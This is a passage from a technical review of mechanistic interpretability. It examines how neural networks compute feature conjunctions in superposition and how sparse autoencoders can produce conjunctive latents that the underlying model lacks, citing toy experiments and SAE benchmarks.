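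A higher bias helps because inactive features greatly outnumber active ones. Pairs with both features active are therefore much rarer than mixed pairs, so their largest noise is smaller and they need less room above the bias. The best bias leaves more of the gap between 1 and 2 for the mixed pairs. When m is far above every power of s, this reduces the required width by a factor of four under either criterion. Li and colleagues point out that, at a fixed width, the same change raises the number of features the layer can handle to the fourth power.

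When m = s⁴, reading conjunctions directly takes 50 s log s dimensions, but recovering single features takes only 18 s log s. A network could therefore use fewer dimensions if it first turned every feature into an exact 0 or 1 with threshold units and then applied AND gates. The direct method needs more dimensions because its bias must separate the smallest sum of two active features from the largest sum of an active and an inactive one. The bias must therefore allow for extreme noise from three active features and one inactive feature, while recovering single features involves only one of each. The difference disappears when m is far larger than every power of s. Even ANDs of three or more features then need only 2 s log m dimensions, whereas the OR of two features needs 18 s log m.

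### How often the threshold units fail

Li and colleagues checked these formulas by simulation. They worked out the exact joint distribution of the dot products, so they could sample the largest and smallest values without constructing the directions. In one set of runs, 1,024 of 1,024⁴ (about a trillion) features were active, and they took 4,096 random draws for each setting.

With 164,032 dimensions, threshold units recovered every individual feature in 4,056 draws, but no rule for pairwise AND got every pair right in any draw. With 369,072 dimensions, a bias of about 1.6 got every AND right in 3,984 draws (97%), while a bias of 1.5 did so in only two draws.

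The large-s formula is only approximate for 1,024 active features. It gives a threshold of 50 s log s, or about 355,000 dimensions, while exact normal quantiles give about 273,000. At 273,000 dimensions, the recommended bias succeeds on 15% of draws, and reaching 99% takes about 1.5 times that width.

Li and colleagues ran a more extreme test, raising the number of features to 1,024⁶⁴ and using a bias of 3/2. At 1.5 times the threshold width, none of the 4,096 draws had errors, but the exact calculation gave an expected 2.8 × 10¹⁹ wrong outputs per draw. No network has that many features, but the test shows that a sample average can be far too low when rare inputs produce enormous numbers of errors.

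The share of wrong outputs is even less informative. At the 273,000-dimension threshold, 85% of draws contain at least one error, yet the expected fraction of wrong outputs is 7 × 10⁻²², because almost all pairs have two inactive members, which the units reject easily. Li and colleagues prove that this fraction goes to zero whenever d grows faster than s, however large m is.

All these thresholds assume that the active features are chosen at random, independently of their directions. If an adversary who knows the directions chooses the active features, a bias of 3/2 requires a width of order s² log m, again for m far above every power of s. The adversary can activate A, leave B inactive and pick the other active features from those that point slightly towards a + b. Their contributions all have the same sign, so the noise grows in proportion to s instead of √s. Natural data probably lies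 between the random and adversarial cases, because some features occur together far more often than by chance.

Anything else in the stored vector adds noise too. Li and colleagues find that if the features being read make up only a quarter of the active directions, every threshold becomes four times as large. A layer of a language model also carries information about position, syntax and topic, so a probe for a few kinds of feature could need much more width than those features alone would require.

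The model also restricts its probes to the two feature directions, whereas a trained probe can use any direction and might cancel some of the interference. Li and colleagues prove that below the 2 s log m threshold, no choice of weights and bias shared across units gets every output right, but they leave open whether units tuned separately to each pair could. The results also assume Gaussian directions, and the corresponding thresholds for learned directions are unknown.

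With a different way of storing features, the width can be far smaller. Li and colleagues number the features and store the coefficients of a polynomial that is zero at the active ones. If features 3 and 5 are active, the polynomial is

P(y) = (y − 3)²(y − 5)² = y⁴ − 16y³ + 94y² − 240y + 225.

The leading coefficient is always 1, so four numbers are enough. A single threshold unit can read "i AND j" by checking whether P(i) + P(j) is below 1/2, because for fixed i and j this sum is a linear function of the stored coefficients. P is a non-negative integer at every integer, so the sum is 0 if both features are active and at least 1 otherwise. In general, 2s numbers make every pairwise AND readable, however many features there are. The coefficients become too large for the code to be practical, but a threshold unit can still read any of these conjunctions from it, even though it stores only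 which features are active.

### What a probe's success depends on

A linear classifier is a threshold unit, so these results apply to the usual probe for "red AND circle". Testing a single pair takes much less width than the width thresholds above, which require every pair to be right at once. In a purely additive layer with 1,000 dimensions and 20 active features, the noise in the sum of two dot products is about 0.2. With a bias of 3/2, the probe wrongly accepts a red square about 0.6% of the time. It could therefore score above 99% on a balanced test even though the layer has no component for the conjunction.

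An SAE latent's encoder is another such threshold unit. The next table compares an additive layer with a random one, assuming low noise and balanced combinations of the two features.

| Test | Layer that only adds features | Layer with random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier for AND | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Linear read-off for AND with error below 1/4 on all four combinations | Fails | Succeeds |
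| Linear classifier for XOR | At most 75% correct | Succeeds |
| Interaction term outside the span of the separate responses | Absent | Present |

The last three tests can rule out a purely additive layer, but they cannot show that training produced the interaction term. To show that, a researcher needs to compare the trained network with untrained copies on both the accuracy of the read-off and the size of the interaction term. The comparison should also include pairs of features whose conjunction is not useful for the task. A conjunction that scores higher on these measures than it does in the untrained copies, and higher than those other pairs, is better evidence of learning than high accuracy alone.

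Even then, later layers may ignore the conjunction. Hänni and colleagues warn that a successful probe and a direction that explains 80% of a concept's variance may not, even together, be strong evidence that the model uses the concept. The same warning applies to features found by SAEs. On Shi and colleagues' scale, a successful probe establishes accessibility for the kind of decoder the researcher chose.

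## What trained networks do on conjunction tasks

Gradient descent can train a small network to compute many ANDs on shared neurons, but so far it has not exactly reproduced either of the sparse constructions. Networks trained to compute the AND of every pair learn dense weights much like those of a random layer. Networks trained on a chosen list of ANDs learn something close to output channels, although the clearest examples have at least as many neurons as ANDs.

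In an early experiment on computation in superposition, Elhage and colleagues trained a ReLU network to output the absolute value of each input rather than conjunctions of inputs. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), this takes two neurons per input if no neurons are shared. When the inputs were sparse, the network shared neurons and handled more inputs than it could have with two neurons for each. Newgas points out that the hidden layer was narrower than the input, so the network had to compress the inputs as well as the computation, and the two are hard to separate in this experiment.

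### Training on every pair at once

Newgas isolated the computation by giving each of 100 boolean inputs its own coordinate and each of the 4,950 pairs its own output. One ReLU layer, with 20 to 10,000 neurons, and a trained linear read-off connected the inputs to the outputs. In most runs the layer had 1,000 neurons and exactly three inputs were active. The loss gave equal total weight to pairs with two, one and no active inputs, and training used weight decay.

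Each trained neuron used every input. Its weights took only two values, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, with no visible pattern in which inputs got which value. These weights averaged nearly zero, so other active inputs were about as likely to lower a neuron's total as to raise it.

For any pair A and B, the neurons therefore fall into four groups. The table uses these weights and a bias of 0.05, which Newgas chose for illustration, and ignores other active inputs. The last column gives each group's interaction term.

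| Weights from A and B | Share of neurons | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Read-off weight | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1 | 56% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 | +4 | 0 |
| 0.1, −0.25 | 19% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −0.10 |
| −0.25, 0.1 | 19% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | −4 | −0.10 |
| −0.25, −0.25 | 6% | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +4 | +0.05 |
| Read-off | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | | 1 |

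The read-off averages the neurons in each group and combines the four averages using the weights shown. The read-off weight is positive where the two input weights have the same sign, as in a layer of random Gaussian weights.

None of these neurons works like the AND gates of the random-subset construction. A neuron with two positive weights stays above its threshold for all four combinations of A and B, so its response to them is purely additive. The nonlinearity comes from neurons with at least one negative weight, which an active input can switch off. Looking only for neurons that both inputs excite would miss the part of the circuit that computes the conjunction.

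The same design appeared at almost every width, with more noise in narrower layers. Even with 4,950 neurons, enough for one per pair, training did not produce separate AND gates. When Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the read-off, the read-off weights formed a similar pattern. The learned two-valued weights reduced the loss only by a constant factor. A random first layer therefore provides most of what makes the ANDs readable in this network.

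Newgas attributes the preference for dense weights partly to noise. He estimates that the variance of a read-off is proportional to s²/d for the dense circuit and to s/(pd) when each neuron reads a random subset containing a fraction p of the inputs. With p = log² m / √d, as in the theorem, the dense circuit is less noisy once the layer is wide enough.

This argument is weak at the widths Newgas trained. For 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, the theorem's p is about 0.67 with natural logarithms, so its subsets would not be sparse either. With the constants in Newgas's formulas, the dense circuit has less noise at s = 3 only if p is below about 0.03, and the theorem's p falls that low only at around 470,000 neurons. The comparison also leaves out the systematic error of random subsets, which grows with p. Newgas's other explanation, weight decay, applies at any width. It penalises squared weights,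 so it favours many small weights over a few large ones.

The dense circuit needs sparse inputs. With denser inputs, some networks instead learned the additive answer 0.4(x₁ + x₂). The coefficient 0.4 minimises the squared error of a sum with no constant term if the three kinds of pair count equally. Other networks left their first-layer weights near their initial values and relied entirely on the read-off. With 50 active inputs and 100 neurons, the neurons with two negative weights no longer contributed to the read-off. Newgas did not run a full sweep over sparsity and width, so where the circuit breaks down is known only roughly.

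### Training on a chosen list of ANDs

Adler and colleagues trained networks to decide whether at least one AND on a fixed list is true. Their main example has 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and eight ANDs, with each input in exactly one AND. The training set had 30,000 examples with two to six active inputs each, and at least one AND was true in about half of the examples.

The raw weight matrix shows no obvious structure. Adler and colleagues placed the columns of paired inputs side by side and kept only the neurons with a positive weight to the output. In every remaining row, the two inputs of a pair had nearly identical weights. For example, inputs 3 and 11 had positive weights to neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15, and inputs 9 and 13 shared neurons 0, 6, 8 and 14. These sets of neurons are the theory's output channels, and they overlap in neurons 0 and 6.

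Inputs 3 and 4 belong to different ANDs but share neurons 0 and 4, so activating both gives some false evidence that an AND is satisfied. Both inputs also excite neuron 3, whose negative output weight helps cancel this evidence. When input 3 appears with its true partner, input 11, neuron 3 is much less active because its weight from input 11 is negative. In general, the neurons with negative output weights had input weights of opposite signs for the two members of a pair, so they responded when one was present without the other.

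Newgas's network follows the same sign rule, but here the rule is visible in the weights. Newgas's network has a separate read-off for each pair, which can adapt to whatever signs the neurons have. A network with one output has only one output weight per neuron, which all eight ANDs must share. The two input weights in each pair must therefore have the same sign at neurons with positive output weights and opposite signs at neurons with negative ones.

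That trace is strong enough to recover the formula. Adler and colleagues took the absolute values of the first-layer weights and paired each input with the input whose weight column correlated most closely with its own. They tested ten random formulas for each combination of network size and training-set size. Whenever a network had enough training data to generalise well, the method recovered nearly every pair without running the network.

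The biases also loosely fit the theory. Over ten training runs on ANDs, the neurons with positive output weights had an average bias of −0.61, so a single active input had less effect than two together. In networks trained on the OR of all inputs, which needs no threshold, the average was 0.008.

In this example, gradient descent spreads an AND over several shared neurons even when it could give each AND its own. This is not computation in superposition, because the network has twice as many neurons as ANDs. Adler and colleagues suggest that training finds overlapping codes more often because there are many more of them.

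Adler and colleagues looked for a capacity limit with ANDs of four inputs. Their networks had 32 inputs, 16, 32 or 64 neurons, and between 2 and 64 ANDs to compute. Errors began to accumulate when the number of ANDs reached the number of neurons, and they write that these networks do not really achieve superposition.

Their explanation is that the positive weights run out. About half of the neurons have a positive output weight, and about half of the input weights to each of those are positive, which leaves dm/4 useful weights. An AND needs four of them at every neuron in its code. If codes rarely share weights, m' ANDs can therefore have an average of

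dm / (16m')

neurons each. For 32 inputs, 32 neurons and 32 ANDs the formula gives two neurons per AND, which is almost exactly what the trained networks had. Errors began when the average fell to between 1.5 and 2. Random signs would already give each AND about one such neuron, so at this point the codes are only modestly more common than chance.

The formula also suggests that the limit of one AND per neuron is specific to this experiment. Two neurons per AND corresponds to m' = dm/32, which equals d only because there are 32 inputs. With 320 inputs, the same rule would allow ten ANDs per neuron, but Adler and colleagues do not report that experiment.

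Codes for a conjunction can appear in the weights before the network computes it correctly, so finding a code is not enough to show that the network does so. In networks with 32 neurons and four ANDs, the codes in the neurons with positive output weights stopped growing after the second pass through the training data. The error at that point was still around 55%, no better than guessing on balanced data. It disappeared only after the neurons with negative output weights had rearranged their signs to detect incomplete ANDs.

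One task came closer to having more conjunctions than neurons. A network with 128 inputs and 128 neurons had to detect four consecutive active inputs anywhere in the row, which is an OR of 125 four-way ANDs. Only 70 neurons, all with negative biases, carried codes for these ANDs. Each AND used about 13 of them, so each neuron took part in about 23 ANDs. Using these neurons alone, Adler and colleagues identified the exact set of four-input runs on 83% of test inputs. The network had therefore learned where the runs were, although it was trained only to give a yes-or-no answer. The codes alone gave false alarms on 6.8% of negative inputs, compared with 0.7% for the full network, so the other neurons also contributed to its accuracy.

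A network may also learn different conjunctions from those in its task description. Adler and colleagues trained a network on a formula of the form "(A or B) and (C or D) and …". Its neurons computed "neither A nor B", "neither C nor D" and so on, rather than the ORs, and the output turned negative if any of these was true. This is logically equivalent to the formula, but the conjunctions are of absent features rather than present ones.

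### A hundred functions on fifty neurons

The strongest claims about learned computation in superposition concern a task with no conjunctions. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute ReLU(x) separately for each of 100 sparse inputs between −1 and 1. A network without superposition could compute 50 of these functions exactly and ignore the rest, which gives a squared error of about 0.083 per active feature, averaged over all features. The trained network had a lower error, and Braun and colleagues took this as evidence that it computed more functions than it had neurons.

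Their network did not receive the inputs directly. It stored them along random directions in 1,000 dimensions, and a residual connection added the stored inputs to the layer's output. Random directions in that many dimensions have dot products of about 0.03, so each input leaked slightly into the outputs for the others. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, showed that the neurons were therefore fitting

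y = ReLU(x) + Mx,

where the matrix M contains the corrections for this leakage. The second term is linear, so a network can reduce its loss by fitting part of M without computing any additional ReLU functions.

When Bhagat and colleagues set the mixing matrix M to zero, the network no longer beat the naive solution on sparse inputs. A network trained with mixing returned to the naive loss as soon as they continued training it without mixing. With random matrices, the loss fell as the entries of M grew to about 0.03, then rose again. The neurons' input and output weights lay mostly in the 50 directions that M amplified most.

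Without mixing, sharing neurons cannot reduce the squared error on inputs with one active feature of value 1. There are 100 such inputs, and the output is a linear function of 50 neurons, so the network's 100 output vectors all lie in a 50-dimensional subspace. The correct outputs are 100 perpendicular vectors of length 1, and their squared distances from any 50-dimensional subspace add up to exactly 50, which is also the total squared error of the naive solution. With mixing, the correct outputs extend further in some directions than in others, so 50 neurons can fit the directions where they extend furthest and leave a smaller error.

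In the trained network, every feature drew on several neurons and produced a similar response, at about 70% of full strength. An accidental term in the target caused these apparent signs of superposition. Bhagat and colleagues did not fully explain the network, since a solution they built from M alone beat the naive loss but not the trained network. Shi and colleagues also note that the published curves come from single runs without error bars. Even so, the disappearance of the advantage at M = 0 is strong evidence against the original interpretation.

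### Changing the loss

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection, so that the target was exactly ReLU(x), and trained the network on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. Each feature was active with probability 0.02. With squared error, the network still computed only half of the functions. With the fourth power, it computed all 100 about equally well, and its loss was 28 times lower than that of the naive solution. Every other exponent they tried between 2.5 and 8 also spread the error evenly over the features.

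Raising errors to the fourth power gives one large error far more weight than many small ones. In the trained network, a feature's own output has about 81% of the correct strength, an error of 0.19. By the calculation above, the squared errors for inputs with a single active feature must average at least 0.5 per input, so most of the squared error has to leak into the other 99 outputs. If it spread evenly, each of these would be off by about 0.07. The fourth powers of all 100 errors would then add up to about 0.0035, compared with an average of 0.5 for the naive solution, a ratio of about 140. The measured advantage is smaller, as expected when leakage is uneven and several features can be active together.

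The shared solution is no better than the naive one by total squared error on these inputs. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also report a much lower squared error per feature, but they measure it only when that feature is positive, so it excludes leakage into outputs that should be zero. The shared solution computes every function with moderate error. A later layer with thresholds could remove many small errors, but it could not recover the 50 functions missing from the naive solution.

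The learned weights form a sparse code. Each feature connects to five to seven of the 50 neurons with large positive weights (about 0.34) and to the rest with small negative weights (about −0.02). Each neuron has large positive weights from 10 to 12 features. The decoder is almost proportional to the encoder's pseudoinverse, the matrix that undoes the encoding as closely as 50 neurons allow.

To test whether these neurons identify a feature, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activation values that one feature produced on its code neurons, placed them on another feature's code neurons, and ran the decoder. For every pair of features with codes of equal length, the decoder's largest output was for the feature whose neurons received the values. The set of neurons therefore determines which feature the decoder identifies, and the exact activation values matter little. The test covers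 only the decoder and only one feature at a time, so it does not show how well the network separates features that are active together.

A network rebuilt from the list of code neurons and three numbers had a loss 1.13 times that of the trained network. The three numbers were one weight for neurons in a feature's code, one for all other neurons, and a scale for the decoder. Replacing the learned codes with random ones raised the loss ratio to between 1.7 and 2, but designed codes with equal lengths and small overlaps gave a ratio of 1.12. Which neurons are in each code therefore hardly matters, as long as the codes overlap little.

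Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim see the result as an empirical, though inexact, instance of the sparse codes that Hänni and colleagues proposed. The average code length of 5.5 cannot distinguish that proposal from Adler and Shavit's, because it falls between √d (about 7 for this network) and log m (about 4.6) when all constants are set to 1. In a version with 1,000 features and 500 neurons, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim again found the error spread over all the features, but they did not check whether the weights formed the same code.

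Sparse codes can also arise under a loss that compares probability distributions. Gibson (2026), in *Neural networks learn bloom filters*, used such a loss to train a small ReLU network to assign equal probability to a few active tokens out of a large vocabulary. The network gave each token a sparse set of neurons, and the positions of the large input weights exactly matched those of the large output weights. A token got a high score when the active tokens' sets together covered its own, so an absent token could occasionally score high by accident. Gibson only partly explains the mechanism.

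### What a learned conjunction looks like

A comparison of the U-AND and ReLU networks shows that sharing neurons and computing conjunctions affect the activations differently. In Newgas's illustration, the interaction term for a pair is about 70% as long as the layer's response to one of the inputs, and nearly all of it lies outside the span of the two separate responses, so the layer adds a component that neither input produces alone. The figure for a layer of random Gaussian weights is close to this, at 60%, so one could not tell from the size of the interaction term that Newgas's layer was trained.

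When two features are active at full strength in the ReLU network, their interaction term is only about 8% as long as the response to one of them alone. This term comes from the small negative weights, which slightly weaken both responses, so it lies almost entirely within the span of those responses. The network therefore computes nothing that meets the standard for a conjunctive feature, even though every neuron is shared. Its task doesn't require conjunctive features, since each output depends on a single input. The experiment supports the claim that gradient descent can learn sparse shared codes, but not the claim that it uses them to compute ANDs.

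The first-layer weights show a learned conjunction only if the task singles out particular pairs of inputs, as the list of eight ANDs did and U-AND did not. Language models presumably need only some conjunctions, so they are closer to the list of eight. But their features do not have separate input coordinates, so one would have to know the feature directions before comparing how the features connect to the neurons.

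Whether sharing neurons is worthwhile depends on the loss. With three of 100 inputs active, the AND is true for 3 pairs, while 291 pairs have one active input and 4,656 have none. Newgas gave the three groups equal total weight, so an error on a true AND counted 97 times as much as an error on a pair with one active input, and about 1,550 times as much as an error on a pair with none. Without this weighting, squared error would again give little reason to share. If exactly two inputs were active, no linear read-off from 1,000 neurons could reduce the total squared error by more than about 20% compared with always answering 0, and computing 1,000 of the ANDs exactly would achieve nearly all of that reduction. The weighting therefore has much the same effect as the fourth power in the ReLU task, since both penalize missing answers more heavily relative to slight leakage.

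A language model's loss applies to its predictions, not to its internal conjunctions, so nobody knows which kind of error in those conjunctions it effectively penalises. If a false conjunction rarely changes the next word but a missing one often does, training should favour sharing. If small leakages add up to wrong predictions, computing fewer conjunctions precisely may be better. Shi and colleagues caution that the ReLU experiments show the effect of the loss for one task and architecture, not a general rule about when networks compute in superposition.

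All of these networks are also shallow, so none has to pass its conjunctions through several compressed layers, where errors could accumulate. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether deeper networks would learn anything like the error-correcting layers of Hänni and colleagues.

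## How a dictionary learner creates a conjunction that the model lacks

A dictionary learner can return a latent for "red AND circle" from a layer that only adds the two features. The learner's training objective rewards merging features that appear together, and its encoder contains the nonlinearity needed to detect when both are present.

### What merging saves

Suppose a and b are perpendicular directions of length 1 and both features are present, so the activation is a + b. Assume also that every decoder direction has length 1, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the directions longer and the latents weaker.

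With one latent per feature, both latents fire at strength 1, so the L1 penalty, which sums the strengths, is 2. A composite latent with direction (a + b)/√2 reconstructs the same activation by firing at √2, which lowers the L1 penalty to about 1.41. An L0 penalty, which counts active latents, falls from 2 to 1. For n features that always appear together, merging lowers the L1 penalty from n to √n and the L0 penalty from n to 1.

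Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, pointed out that merging does not increase sparsity if the separate latents still fire. Those latents have to switch off when both features are present, which requires negative encoder weights. Three latents can do this exactly. In the table, x₁ and x₂ are the dot products of the activation with a and b.

| Latent | Encoder computes | Neither | A only | B only | Both |
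|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A without B | ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B without A | ReLU(x₂ − x₁) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | √2 · ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |
| L1 cost of these three | | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| L1 cost of one latent per feature | | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The decoder rebuilds the activation without error in all four cases. The layer has no interaction term, so all three logical conditions come from the SAE's encoder.

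The third latent is an AND gate like those in earlier sections, and any bias from 1 up to just below 2 would work. A bias of 1.5 leaves equal room for noise on either side. But when both features are present, x₁ + x₂ exceeds that bias by 0.5, so the encoder has to multiply the excess by 2.83 to reach the right strength, instead of by 1.41 as with a bias of 1. This also doubles the noise. A JumpReLU SAE avoids this trade-off because its latents output their full input above a learned threshold and 0 below it.

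A TopK SAE, which keeps only the k strongest latents, can compute an AND without a threshold. Suppose k = 1 and the encoder vectors are a, b and (a + b)/√2. On a alone, the first latent's activation is 1 and the composite's is 0.71, so the SAE keeps the first. On a + b, the composite's activation is 1.41 and the other two are each 1, so the SAE keeps the composite. Competition between latents therefore makes the composite active only when a and b are both present.

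### When a composite earns its place

A dictionary has a limited number of latents, so a composite takes a slot that another feature could use. In Till's example, the SAE has three latents and the layer has three features: A and B, which are common, and C, which is rare. The SAE can learn one latent per feature, or it can leave out C and learn the three latents in the table.

If the loss is the squared error plus λ times the L1 penalty, we can calculate which option gives the lower loss. The penalty makes each active latent fire λ/2 below the strength that would minimize the squared error. With this shrinkage included, the composite reduces the loss by λ(2 − √2) − λ²/4 each time A and B occur together. A latent for C, at right angles to the others, reduces it by (1 − λ/2)² each time C occurs.

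| Penalty weight λ | Saved per joint occurrence of A and B | Saved per occurrence of C | The composite wins if A and B co-occur more often than C occurs by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.012 | 0.98 | 84 |
| 0.1 | 0.056 | 0.90 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 2.4 |

A and B don't have to be correlated. If each appears independently on 10% of inputs, they occur together on 1%. A feature that appears once in 10,000 inputs is a hundred times rarer, so the composite displaces it at all three penalty weights. A researcher would then find a conjunction that the model never computed and miss a feature that the model has.

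A larger dictionary gives C a latent too, but it doesn't remove the incentive to learn a conjunction. Once every feature has its own latent, a spare one can still lower the L1 penalty by covering a frequent pair, however small λ is. With three colours and three shapes, which can be completely independent, six latents can describe every object, with two active at a time. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, use this case to show how a larger SAE could instead learn nine latents, one per combination, and activate only one at a time.

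The incentive is strongest when the alternatives exclude each other, as colours of one object do. If A occurs with B and D at once, the composites "A and B" and "A and D" both fire and count A twice. In a reply to a commenter, Apollo Research gave an example with two sets of nine features, where on average three features from each set are active. Representing the 18 features separately takes six active latents, while representing them as 81 pairs takes nine, so an SAE that minimises the number of active latents should learn the separate features.

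That conclusion depends on the penalty. If exactly three features from each set are active, the nine pair latents can rebuild the activation exactly by each firing at √2/3. Their total L1 penalty is 3√2, or about 4.2, compared with 6 for the separate features. An L1 penalty would therefore still favour the pairs if the dictionary had 81 latents available for them. When the number of active features varies, pair latents firing at a fixed strength no longer add up to the right activation, which weakens the case for pairs.

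Till also used the incentive to explain feature splitting, in which a latent from a small dictionary is replaced by several more specific ones in a larger dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for "the" in mathematical prose that split into one for complex analysis and another for topology and abstract algebra. They suggested that the model itself has features this specific. On Till's account, the model has a feature for "the" and others for the topics, and the larger SAE has room for more of their combinations. This would explain why such latents point in similar directions. If "the" and two topics are mutually perpendicular, the composites for "the" with each topic have a cosine of 1/2. However, genuine conjunctive features that share an input could form similar clusters, so the clusters aren't enough to tell which account is right.

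### One feature that implies another

A dictionary can learn a false conjunction without a spare latent when one feature occurs only with another. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with four latents on sums of four perpendicular features. Feature 0 was present on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. This fits the arithmetic above, because the most common pair appeared on only 1.25% of inputs, and using a latent for that pair instead of a single feature would have raised the loss.

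Chanin and colleagues then let feature 1 appear only when feature 0 was present. The SAE learned one latent that fired when feature 0 appeared without feature 1, and another that fired on feature 1 and had a decoder direction combining both features. The L1 penalty for the two features fell from 0.30 to 0.27 per input, with the same number of latents and no loss of accuracy. They call this absorption, because the more specific latent incorporates the direction of the general one.

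Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in SAEs trained on language models. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a latent fired on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", which had its own latent. When the model had to name the first letter of "short", switching off the "short" latent had by far the largest effect of any latent. The effect almost vanished once they removed the "starts with S" component from that latent's direction. So the activation contained the letter information, and the SAE had moved it into the "short" latent. The rule "starts with S, unless the word is 'short'" describes the encoder and is not evidence that the model treats "short" as an exception. Every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, showed some absorption.

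### Which features the toy data contained

The toy study of composed features shows how much the dataset matters. Every input paired one feature from each of two sets, x and y. The network stored x₁ and x₂ in opposite directions along one axis of a plane, and y₁ and y₂ along the other. In the first dataset, the paired features always had equal strength, so every activation lay on a diagonal. A co-author therefore accepted that the pairs were the dataset's natural axes.

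A second dataset gave the two features independent strengths, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The activations now filled a square, yet the SAEs learned the diagonals even more consistently, because the diagonals have a lower L1 penalty. Four latents along the original axes have an average penalty of E[x + y] = 1, while four along the diagonals average E[√2 · max(x, y)] = 0.94, which is 6% lower. Both sets reconstruct every activation exactly, so the diagonals also have the lower total loss. A few SAEs found the original features at high learning rates and low L1 weights, but other runs with the same settings learned the diagonals and reached a lower loss.

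One commenter considered this a success because, in his view, the activations contain no information about which axes the experimenters had chosen. This objection holds for the first dataset, where no experiment on the SAE could show that it had failed. In the second dataset, however, the strengths along the original axes are statistically independent and those along the diagonals are not, so a method that looks for independent components could tell the two sets of axes apart. There is also a reason to call the original four the network's features, because the toy network's output layer reads each one separately.

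In a third dataset, three quarters of the inputs contained only one feature. By the same calculation, the average sparsity penalty was 0.63 for the original axes and 0.77 for the diagonals. The original axes have the lower penalty once more than about 22% of inputs contain a single feature. The SAEs found the original features more often than before, but still not reliably. The sparsity penalty can't explain the remaining failures, because with four latents it was lower for the correct dictionary. These look like failures of optimisation, which may be more common in a plane than in a layer with thousands of dimensions.

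### Latents that combine smaller dictionaries' latents

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and also used two public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. Their method, SAE stitching, inserts latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. A better reconstruction means that the latent carried information the smaller SAE lacked, and a worse one means that the smaller SAE already represented that information.

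Leask and colleagues predicted the outcome from the latents' directions. They counted a latent as new if its cosine with every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 for GPT-2 or 0.4 for Gemma. Many latents were new. Of the rest, some were finer versions of a single latent in the smaller SAE, while others closely matched several of its latents at once, as a composite would. The GPT-2 cutoff may undercount composites because it would classify an equal mixture of three perpendicular directions as new. Such a mixture has a cosine of 0.58 with each direction, whereas an equal mixture of two has a cosine of 0.71, just above the cutoff.

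They then trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The meta-SAE describes each latent as a sum of a few "meta-latents". For example, it decomposed a latent for Einstein into meta-latents including "scientist", "Germany" and "prominent figures". In general, meta-latents resembled the latents of smaller SAEs.

The result shows that many latents' directions are largely sums of more general ones, but not whether the model also has an Einstein feature. If the model represents red circles as a + b + c, where c is a genuine interaction term, merging the parts benefits an SAE even more. Three separate latents incur an L1 penalty of 3 and one merged latent incurs √3, a reduction of 1.27, compared with 0.59 when there are only two parts. A meta-SAE would then find "red" and "circle" in the merged latent and leave a third of its squared length unexplained, unless it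 had a meta-latent for c. The remainder is therefore the informative part of the decomposition, and a list of recognisable meta-latents reveals little about it. The meta-SAE is also trained for sparsity, so its meta-latents may themselves be composites.

### Dictionaries tested on known features

When activations are synthetic, the true features are known. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) builds each activation in 768 dimensions by adding the directions of the active features, on average 34 out of 16,384. Many of the features are correlated, and 10,880 of them belong to hierarchies like "animal", "dog" and "golden retriever". Because the activations are additive by construction, any latent that represents a conjunction is an artifact of the SAE.

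The SAEs had 4,096 latents, and each latent was scored on how well it detected the feature closest to its direction. The score, F1, combines the share of the latent's firings that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that it catches. The best type of SAE reached about 0.88. Linear probes trained on the true labels for the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974, so they could recover from the activations most of the information that the SAEs missed.

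Stronger correlations between features improved the SAEs' reconstructions and slightly lowered their F1 scores, as one would expect if SAEs exploit co-occurrence by mixing features. However, a low F1 score doesn't identify the kind of mistake, and a dictionary this narrow also encourages a kind of mixing that doesn't produce a false AND. Suppose B has no latent of its own and is present on a fraction q of the inputs that contain A. The squared error is then lowest if A's latent has a direction proportional to a + qb. This latent has a mixed direction, but it fires whenever A is present, with or without B. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso don't report how many latents fire only on combinations.

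In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four types of SAE on 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. Each SAE had exactly 3,200 latents. When all features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features, and one of them matched only three of the 3,200 directions with a cosine above 0.8. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other three types 7–9%, nearly all of them common features, although all four explained 71% of the variance.

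This setting is crowded, with 20 active features in 100 dimensions. The noise in reading a single feature has a standard deviation of about 0.45, and threshold units would need roughly 800 dimensions to read every feature correctly. The failures therefore don't carry over directly to a language model with thousands of dimensions. But they show that a dictionary can explain most of the variance while nearly all its directions are wrong, so good reconstruction doesn't establish that a conjunctive latent is genuine.

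### Good scores with nearly random directions

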